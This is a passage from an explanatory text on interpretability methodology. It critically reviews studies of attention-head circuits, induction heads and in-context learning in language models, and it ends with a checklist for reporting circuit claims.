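Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-410M, two circuits from the same band shared 44.6% of their combined connections, compared with 43.0% for two circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable but small compared with the variation between repeated searches. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three searches on the same band. Yet a circuit from one search did about as well on test prompts from another search as on those from its own search.

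Measuring this requires edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 at edge level but about 0.97 at source level. Almost any circuit containing the right components would score well at source level, so the scores might not show real differences between circuits.

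The study then tested whether the remaining connections serve only their own band. It added one band's extra connections to the common core and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the band they came from}}.$$

A transfer efficiency near 1 means that the connections also help outside the setting where they were found, and a value near 0 means that they help only in that setting. For Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 0.733 in the new setting and 0.756 in the original one, so the transfer efficiency was 0.97. The same number of random connections added only 0.010. Across the five models, transfer efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97.

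The paper describes the added connections as specific to one band, but they seem to include some shared by two, three or four conditions. In all five models, adding them in their own band closes the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that connections unique to one band add almost nothing. The shared connections would transfer well whatever the unique ones do. Better evidence is that in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap, so the circuits don't need the ones unique to a band.

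The circuits still weren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% on more common words, but circuits from more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of what the others need. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the size difference was absent and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

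As a positive control, the study trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model must copy from the prompt, and after the other it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLPs. The transfer efficiency between the circuits for the two rules in these models was −0.06.

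Changing word frequency doesn't test whether a circuit relies on position, however. The copying prompts all have 21 words, with the target sixth and 15 places from the end, so a positional mechanism would transfer perfectly between frequency bands. An extra test on Pythia-160M removed the ten distractors, which put the target five places from the end. A circuit found on the standard prompts scored 92.4% on those prompts and 88.9% on the shorter ones. Attention to a fixed place 15 words back can't explain the score on the shorter prompts, but attention to the sixth word could, because the target was sixth in both versions.

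Changing the template is also a bigger change than changing the vocabulary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that different templates for the indirect object task, including different name orders, produce systematically different circuits. It also cites an adversarial evaluation in which the published indirect object circuit failed on certain types of ordinary input.

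### Recalling a fact or copying a false one

Claims about individual heads can also depend on the prompts. Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy *Google* or recall *Apple*. They claimed that a few heads decide the outcome by attending to *Google* and raising or lowering its logit, and that they hardly affect *Apple*. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. (The researchers call this ablation, but it strengthens the heads' influence.)

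Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the original study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. The study required that the model know the fact in each prompt, but they found that GPT-2 small put the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After they filtered the data again, the main claims about attention heads held for GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

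They then changed the first word, and separately replaced the repeated sentence with a question such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table shows how many true and copied answers GPT-2 small gave before and after strengthening the same two heads. The first three rows use about 6,100 prompts each, and the last uses 4,329.

| Prompt | True, before | True, after | Copied, before | Copied, after |
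|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Redefine:" and repeated sentence | 304 | 2,722 | 5,794 | 3,177 |
| "Review:" and repeated sentence | 116 | 1,824 | 5,986 | 4,093 |
| "Validate:" and repeated sentence | 380 | 2,888 | 5,676 | 2,870 |
| "Redefine:" and question | 2,158 | 2,751 | 2,171 | 175 |

The heads still had an influence when the first word changed, but its size varied. Changing the question had a much larger effect. About half of the answers were then true even without any intervention, so the original prompts had favoured copying by repeating the sentence word for word.

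The last row also supports the claim about how the heads work. Copied answers fell by 1,996, but true answers rose by only 593. The other 1,403 prompts got a third answer. If the heads promoted the true fact, most of the prompts that stopped getting the copied answer should have gotten the true one. The paper's figure of 94% true answers after the intervention excludes these third answers. When they are included, 64% of answers are true.

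The claim was weakest across subject areas. Strengthening the heads made most answers true in only three categories: cars, computers and telecommunications. In all the others, GPT-2 small still mostly copied the false word. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and nearly all of these asked which company makes a product. The product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", so a true answer to such a prompt doesn't show whether the model recalled a fact or copied a different word. The wording and difficulty of the prompts also vary between categories, and Dotsinski and colleagues don't claim to have separated these causes.

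No small group of decisive heads was found in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the one head that strongly favoured copying, or strengthening the two that most favoured the fact, raised the share of true answers from 15% to at most 22%. The choice between copying and giving the fact may be spread over more heads in this model. The method may also have missed the important heads, because it ranks them by their direct contribution to the logits.

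### Indirect object roles in larger models

Attention heads can play the same role in another model even if their head numbers differ. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the indirect object roles in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about a billion parameters per token. All three models gave the right name a higher logit than the other name on more than 99% of 500 prompts.

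Xu chose the heads for each role by their attention patterns. For example, name-mover candidates attend from the end of the prompt to the right name, and S-inhibition candidates attend from the end to the repeated name. Xu then replaced each group's outputs with their averages. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. An answer counts as correct if the right name is the model's top prediction.

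| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group had the largest harmful effect in each model. Xu concludes that the procedure for finding circuits carries over between models, but the circuits don't.

The comparison with random heads from the same layers supports part of this. Removing OLMo's name-mover candidates caused a drop of 17 points, but the average drop for ten random sets was 9.6, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the candidates' effect isn't clearly larger than that of random heads. For OLMoE's name movers, the drop of 18 points stands out against a random average of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 5.1. Xu describes this effect as 34 times the random one, but the ratio is so large mainly because the random average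 is near zero.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show the role of OLMoE's S-inhibition candidates. Removing them left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95, so they do affect the choice between the names, as the original account says. OLMoE's accuracy was only 58.6% before any heads were removed, because on many prompts its top prediction wasn't a name. A change in accuracy can therefore mean that the model has become more or less likely to produce a name at all, which may be why removing its previous-token heads seemed to help.

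In Pythia, the name movers look useless when removed alone. But when Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition candidates, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 for removing the S-inhibition candidates alone, and the model slightly favored the wrong name. The minimality criterion allows for this situation, in which a component matters only once another is gone. The result also casts doubt on Xu's suggestion that Pythia's name movers merely reflect an answer computed earlier.

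Xu's selection method limits the comparison with GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues defined the S-inhibition heads by their effect on the name movers' queries, whereas Xu selected heads by where they attend. A head can attend to the repeated name for another reason, and a head with the right effect may not be among the top five. Testing whether the candidates play the same role would require patching their outputs into the name movers' queries in each model. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit on 57% of these prompts, compared with 99.3% in the original study. Until someone explains that gap, the new prompts may not be testing quite the same task.

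Other evidence suggests more continuity within one family of models. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the indirect object circuit through training and across Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the algorithm stayed stable while the individual components changed. Xu's three models differ in architecture or training data, and each is a single training run. In Xu's earlier experiment, induction appeared in different heads when one small model was trained repeatedly. Researchers would have to retrain the billion-parameter models to find out whether the most important role also varies by chance.

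## Accepting, narrowing or rejecting the claim

A positive result supports a claim only against rival explanations that predict a different result. If removing head H hurts copying more than removing random heads from the same layers does, H has an intervention effect, the third rung on the ladder of claims, but it may still be a head that always attends to the fourth token.

The table gives verdicts on the claim that H finds the earlier match and copies its successor.

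| Results for H | Verdict |
|---|---|
| H's attention follows the successor to new places, H raises its logit, and patching H from a prompt with another successor raises that word instead | Accept, for the kinds of prompt in the tests |
| The same, but removing H hurts unrelated text just as much | Keep the computation; drop the claim that H matters specifically for copying |
| Removing H hurts copying more than matched controls do, but the answer never moved | Narrow to "H contributes to copying on this template" |
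| On conflict prompts, H attends to the usual place and ignores the match | Reject |
| The model can't do the task on the new prompts, or the test misses known cases | No verdict |

A researcher who narrows a claim should state which part of the original failed or went untested. If they thought of the narrower claim only after seeing the results, they also need to test it on new prompts.

### When a null result counts

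A null result counts against a mechanism only if the test would probably have found it. Suppose a test detects the mechanism with probability $\pi$ when it exists and gives a false positive with probability $\alpha$ when it doesn't. A negative result multiplies the odds that the mechanism exists by

$$\frac{1-\pi}{1-\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\pi$ is 0.95, the odds fall to a nineteenth of what they were. If $\pi$ is only 0.2, they fall by about 16%, so the researcher has learned very little.

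Two failed experiments in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) show that a low prefix-matching score can be poor evidence against copying. The researchers wanted to train a model that couldn't copy, so they penalised it for high prefix-matching scores. When they computed the penalty on repeated random tokens, the model learned to avoid the prefix-matching pattern on those sequences but kept both the pattern and the copying on natural text. When they computed it on the training text itself, the scores fell on both natural and random text, but the model could still copy random sequences because its heads read the answer from a position next to the one that the score measures.

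### Models with known circuits

A positive control estimates $\pi$ by applying the test where the mechanism is known to exist. Researchers seldom know the full circuit for anything in a trained language model, so some build models that implement a circuit they chose.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) do this with a compiler called *Tracr*. The researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations select pairs of positions that meet a condition and average a value over the selected positions. Others change the value at each position separately. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. It turns each select-and-average operation into an attention head and each position-by-position operation into an MLP, then arranges them in layers so that each operation has its inputs. It calculates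 the weights without any training.

The researcher then knows which components are real, such as the two heads of a compiled induction program, and can count how many of them a search method finds and how many others it wrongly includes.

Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the models in *InterpBench* and forced them to use a chosen circuit. Suppose the program adds three digits, and one head has to carry the sum of the first two. On "1 2 3" that sum is 3 and the answer is 6, while on "4 5 6" the sum is 9. If the head's output on the second prompt replaces its output on the first, the model should answer 9 + 3 = 12. Training rewards the model for giving that answer, and for still answering 6 when the copied output comes from a component outside the circuit.

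If a method finds the circuit in 20 out of 20 models built with a known circuit, the researcher can be 95% confident that its detection rate exceeds about 86%, but only for models of that kind. The builders of these models decided which components matter and kept the others from interfering. In a language model, one head may have several functions, another may take over when the first is removed, and different kinds of information may share directions. A method could find the circuit in every built model and still miss a mechanism spread over 20 heads in a language model.

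Failure on a built model is easier to interpret. If a method can't find a circuit under such favourable conditions, its null results on language models are weak evidence that no circuit exists, provided that the test and the method use the same definition of a circuit.

A researcher can get closer to the real conditions by testing for a known effect in the model under study, with the same intervention and a similar level of difficulty. Quirke's function vector shows why difficulty matters. It could supply a missing instruction but could not override an explicit one, and his tests of heads required overriding an explicit instruction.

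### The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads perform most in-context learning in transformers of every size, a much larger claim than the one about H. They tracked 34 models through training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed almost constant. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model assigns about 1.5 times as much probability to the right token. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form the usual two-head circuit, showed neither change.

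The coincidence is striking, but other things could have changed in that window. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may be learning to combine heads from different layers, which could produce both induction heads and separate mechanisms that improve later predictions. For the large models, they also had only about 15 snapshots of the whole training run, which makes a coincidence in time less surprising.

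To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture so that each key mixed in the previous token's key:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. A single head can now match the token before each position without help from an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. This result counts against the rival explanation about combining layers, at least in the smallest models, because a one-layer model has no second layer to combine. But the change isn't specific to induction, because it makes any mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens easier to learn.

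Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from ablation. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the measured in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They considered the ablation evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, where attention and MLP layers can interact. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which have up to 13 billion parameters.

For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives examples of individual heads. One head met the definition of an induction head on random tokens and also attended to the right next word across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.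 These examples show that such heads can do more than literal copying, but not how much of a model's in-context learning depends on them.

The measure is also a problem because ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so a model that only learns to copy will predict the 500th token better. When Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the window, most of the changes involved repeated tokens. The model became better at finishing "Dursleys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Induction heads would produce these changes. But if the measure mostly reflects copying, the ablations mainly show that induction heads are responsible for copying. A claim about in-context learning in general needs to be tested on tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt.

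### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the small share of heads with the highest induction scores from Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B, and tested the models on tasks they had to infer from examples. On abstract pattern tasks, performance fell by up to about 32% and came close to chance. On language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of seeing examples.

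*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* tested a narrower behaviour in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt listed 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. The probability of the word that had followed it in the list fell from 0.0042 with one induction head removed to 0.0002 with 100 removed in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, from 0.043 to 0.014 in Mistral, and from 0.0035 to 0.0016 in Gemma. Llama had hardly any preference for that word to begin with. Removing random heads usually raised the probability. When the task was to repeat a list of 14 letters in order, removing induction heads also impaired performance more than removing random heads in Llama and Qwen.

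These results support a role for induction heads in ordered recall, but the ranking may not have separated those heads cleanly from the rest. The average induction score over all heads in a model was between 0.26 and 0.54, which is surprisingly high for a pattern that usually only a few heads show.

A high induction score also doesn't rule out other roles. Some heads contribute to function vectors, like the one in Quirke's positive control. If a head does both, removing it as an "induction head" also removes its contribution to the function vector.

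In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. They also ablated each group while sparing heads that ranked high for the other role. Few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. This offers another explanation for part of the drop that Crosbie and Shutova measured, without contradicting their measurement.

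Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. They speculated that induction helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. If so, general in-context learning might still originate in induction heads, even though other heads contribute most to it in the finished model. Ablating heads in a finished model can't test this, because it doesn't change how the heads developed.

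### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues tested the developmental claim with Hapax, a training method described in a paper accepted to the EMNLP 2026 main conference. Hapax ignores a model's prediction of any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. In "The cat sat. The cat ran", the second "cat" doesn't count because "The cat" has occurred before, but "ran" does because "cat ran" is a new pair.

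Researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, a method in which 31.7% of the tokens gave no training signal. On repeated random sequences, the Hapax model's final accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether the reduced training signal alone caused this drop, they trained a third model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, this model copied correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

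The Hapax model also had weaker induction heads. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the rise was gradual.

The main test used 34 tasks whose answers the model had to produce from its own knowledge or by a rule, such as giving a country's capital after five examples. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may still occur among the examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with examples that did not include the right answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

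| Tasks | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and length rules (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages and answering questions (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

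With the answers excluded, Hapax did significantly better on 26 tasks and worse on two. The two models also acquired these abilities at about the same time in training, so these abilities can't require the sudden appearance of strong induction heads.

The size of Hapax's advantage is harder to interpret, because Hapax removes the reward for copying and also discourages it. When a token recurs, training counts the next prediction only if the token that followed the earlier occurrence would be wrong. This would help explain why six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the right token's score on the copying test, compared with two in the ordinary model.

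Avoiding repetition also helps when the examples never contain the right answer. On the sentiment task, excluding the answer raised Hapax's accuracy from 17.4% to 36.8%, a gain that understanding the task wouldn't produce alone. The word-form and translation tasks are better evidence, because excluding the answer changed almost nothing there. Hapax put verbs into the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the ordinary model. Part of its advantage on these tasks may still come from not copying a wrong word from the examples.

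Hapax did not eliminate matching either. A head that lowers the probability of an earlier successor still has to find it, so this training can reward matching, the first half of the induction mechanism, while discouraging copying, the second half. The results therefore show that few-shot learning doesn't need strong copying, but they don't show that it can develop without any matching.

The experiment also tests what a model needs in order to learn, which may differ from what an ordinary model uses. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the Hapax model's accuracy declined more gradually as heads were removed. Hapax may have led that model to a different solution.

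Şahin and colleagues then remeasured the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens, using only samples where copying couldn't predict either token. The sudden improvement disappeared in the ordinary model, and the two models no longer differed significantly. This is good evidence that the jump in the original measure came from copying.

The main comparison uses one training run per method. Two more seeds and a pair of larger models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Accuracy was low on many tasks, so more complex kinds of in-context learning may behave differently.

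### The claim that survives

These results support a narrower claim. Induction heads account for much of a model's ability to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and their appearance probably explains most of the sudden improvement during ordinary training in predicting later tokens. Heads with high induction scores can also matter for few-shot tasks, but their scores don't show that they matter because they copy.

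The evidence doesn't support the claim that induction heads perform most in-context learning in general. For tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt, function-vector heads matter more than induction heads in fully trained models, and models can learn such tasks with much weaker induction heads. It remains open how much ordinary large models use matching for these tasks, and whether induction heads speed up the development of function-vector heads when both are present.

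### A rejection that goes too far

Researchers also have to reject rival explanations carefully. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small language models how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times, separated by spaces. Three gave wrong answers, such as 8 or 14. One possible explanation is that attention collapses onto a few of the identical words, so the model misses the rest.

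Venkatesh tested this with entropy. If $a_j$ is the share of the last token's attention that goes to the $j$-th word in the list, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{10} a_j \ln a_j.$$

The entropy of the attention is 0 when all the attention goes to one word and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ when it is spread evenly over ten words. Averaged over all layers, the entropy was between 2.04 and 2.17 in the five models, and replacing one "apple" with "banana" barely changed it. Venkatesh concludes that attention doesn't explain the failure.

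If these values are in nats, as in the formula, they rule out a collapse throughout the model but not in a single head. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads (16 layers of 32). If one head switched from attending evenly to all ten apples to attending to only one, the average entropy over all heads would fall by only $2.30/512 \approx 0.004$, which could be lost in rounding. Averaging the heads' attention before calculating entropy would hide even more. If ten heads each attended to a different apple, their average attention would be even, although each head had collapsed.

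Venkatesh's own analysis of Qwen2.5 3B shows that a layer's average attention can differ greatly from that of a single head. In one late layer, the banana received 0.36 times as much attention as an average apple, but one head in that layer gave it 5.9 times as much attention as an apple.

The comparison with the banana prompt has another weakness. All five models also failed that prompt in the space-separated format, so similar attention on the two prompts doesn't show that attention is the same when a model succeeds. Llama 3.2 3B allows a better comparison because it answers 14 when spaces separate the ten apples and correctly answers 10 when commas do. A researcher could compare each head's entropy in the two formats, then copy the outputs of any unusual heads from the comma run into the space run. If this changed the answer from 14 to 10 and copying the outputs of matched heads didn't,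 the single-head explanation would have strong support.

Venkatesh proposes instead that the model has the right count and a late MLP replaces it with a wrong answer. Part of the evidence is that a linear probe could recover the count from the last token in nearly every layer. But each additional apple also moves the last token one place further, so the probe could be detecting the length of the prompt. Adding filler of varying length before the list would separate the count from the prompt length.

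The ablations give the MLP explanation some direct support. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the late MLP's output with its average on lists of different words changed the answer from 14 to 11 for both ten and eleven apples, and to 13 for twelve. In the 1B model, setting the corresponding MLP's output to zero never produced the right answer. These MLPs contribute to the wrong answers, but a particular head earlier in the model could also contribute.

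The verdict should therefore be that attention doesn't collapse across the whole model, and that the role of individual heads is still unknown.

### What to report

The checklist starts with faults in the experiment, continues with rival mechanisms, and ends with conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

| Report | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The claim, its rivals and the decision rule, with the date on which they were fixed | Fitting the claim to the results |
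| A check that the code changes the intended head and no other | An effect of the wrong intervention |
| The intact model's performance on every set of prompts | Explaining a task that the model can't do |
| Results with the answer at new positions and distances, including conflict prompts | Attention to a fixed place, offset or part of the template |
| Results for each head and layer, alongside any average | Local or opposite effects that cancel out |
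| At least two kinds of ablation, and the prompts behind any replacement values | Damage from unusual values, or a replacement that keeps the signal |
| The exact difference between patched prompts, and a control with the same answer | Transfer of the answer or general context instead of the claimed signal |
| Effects on held-out prompts, compared with at least 19 matched random sets | Selection, chance and the general importance of a layer |
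| The effect on an unrelated task that the model does about equally well | General damage |
| Results on new templates, and on other models if the claim covers them | A claim broader than the cases tested |
| For each null result, a positive control and its detection rate | A test too weak to find the mechanism |
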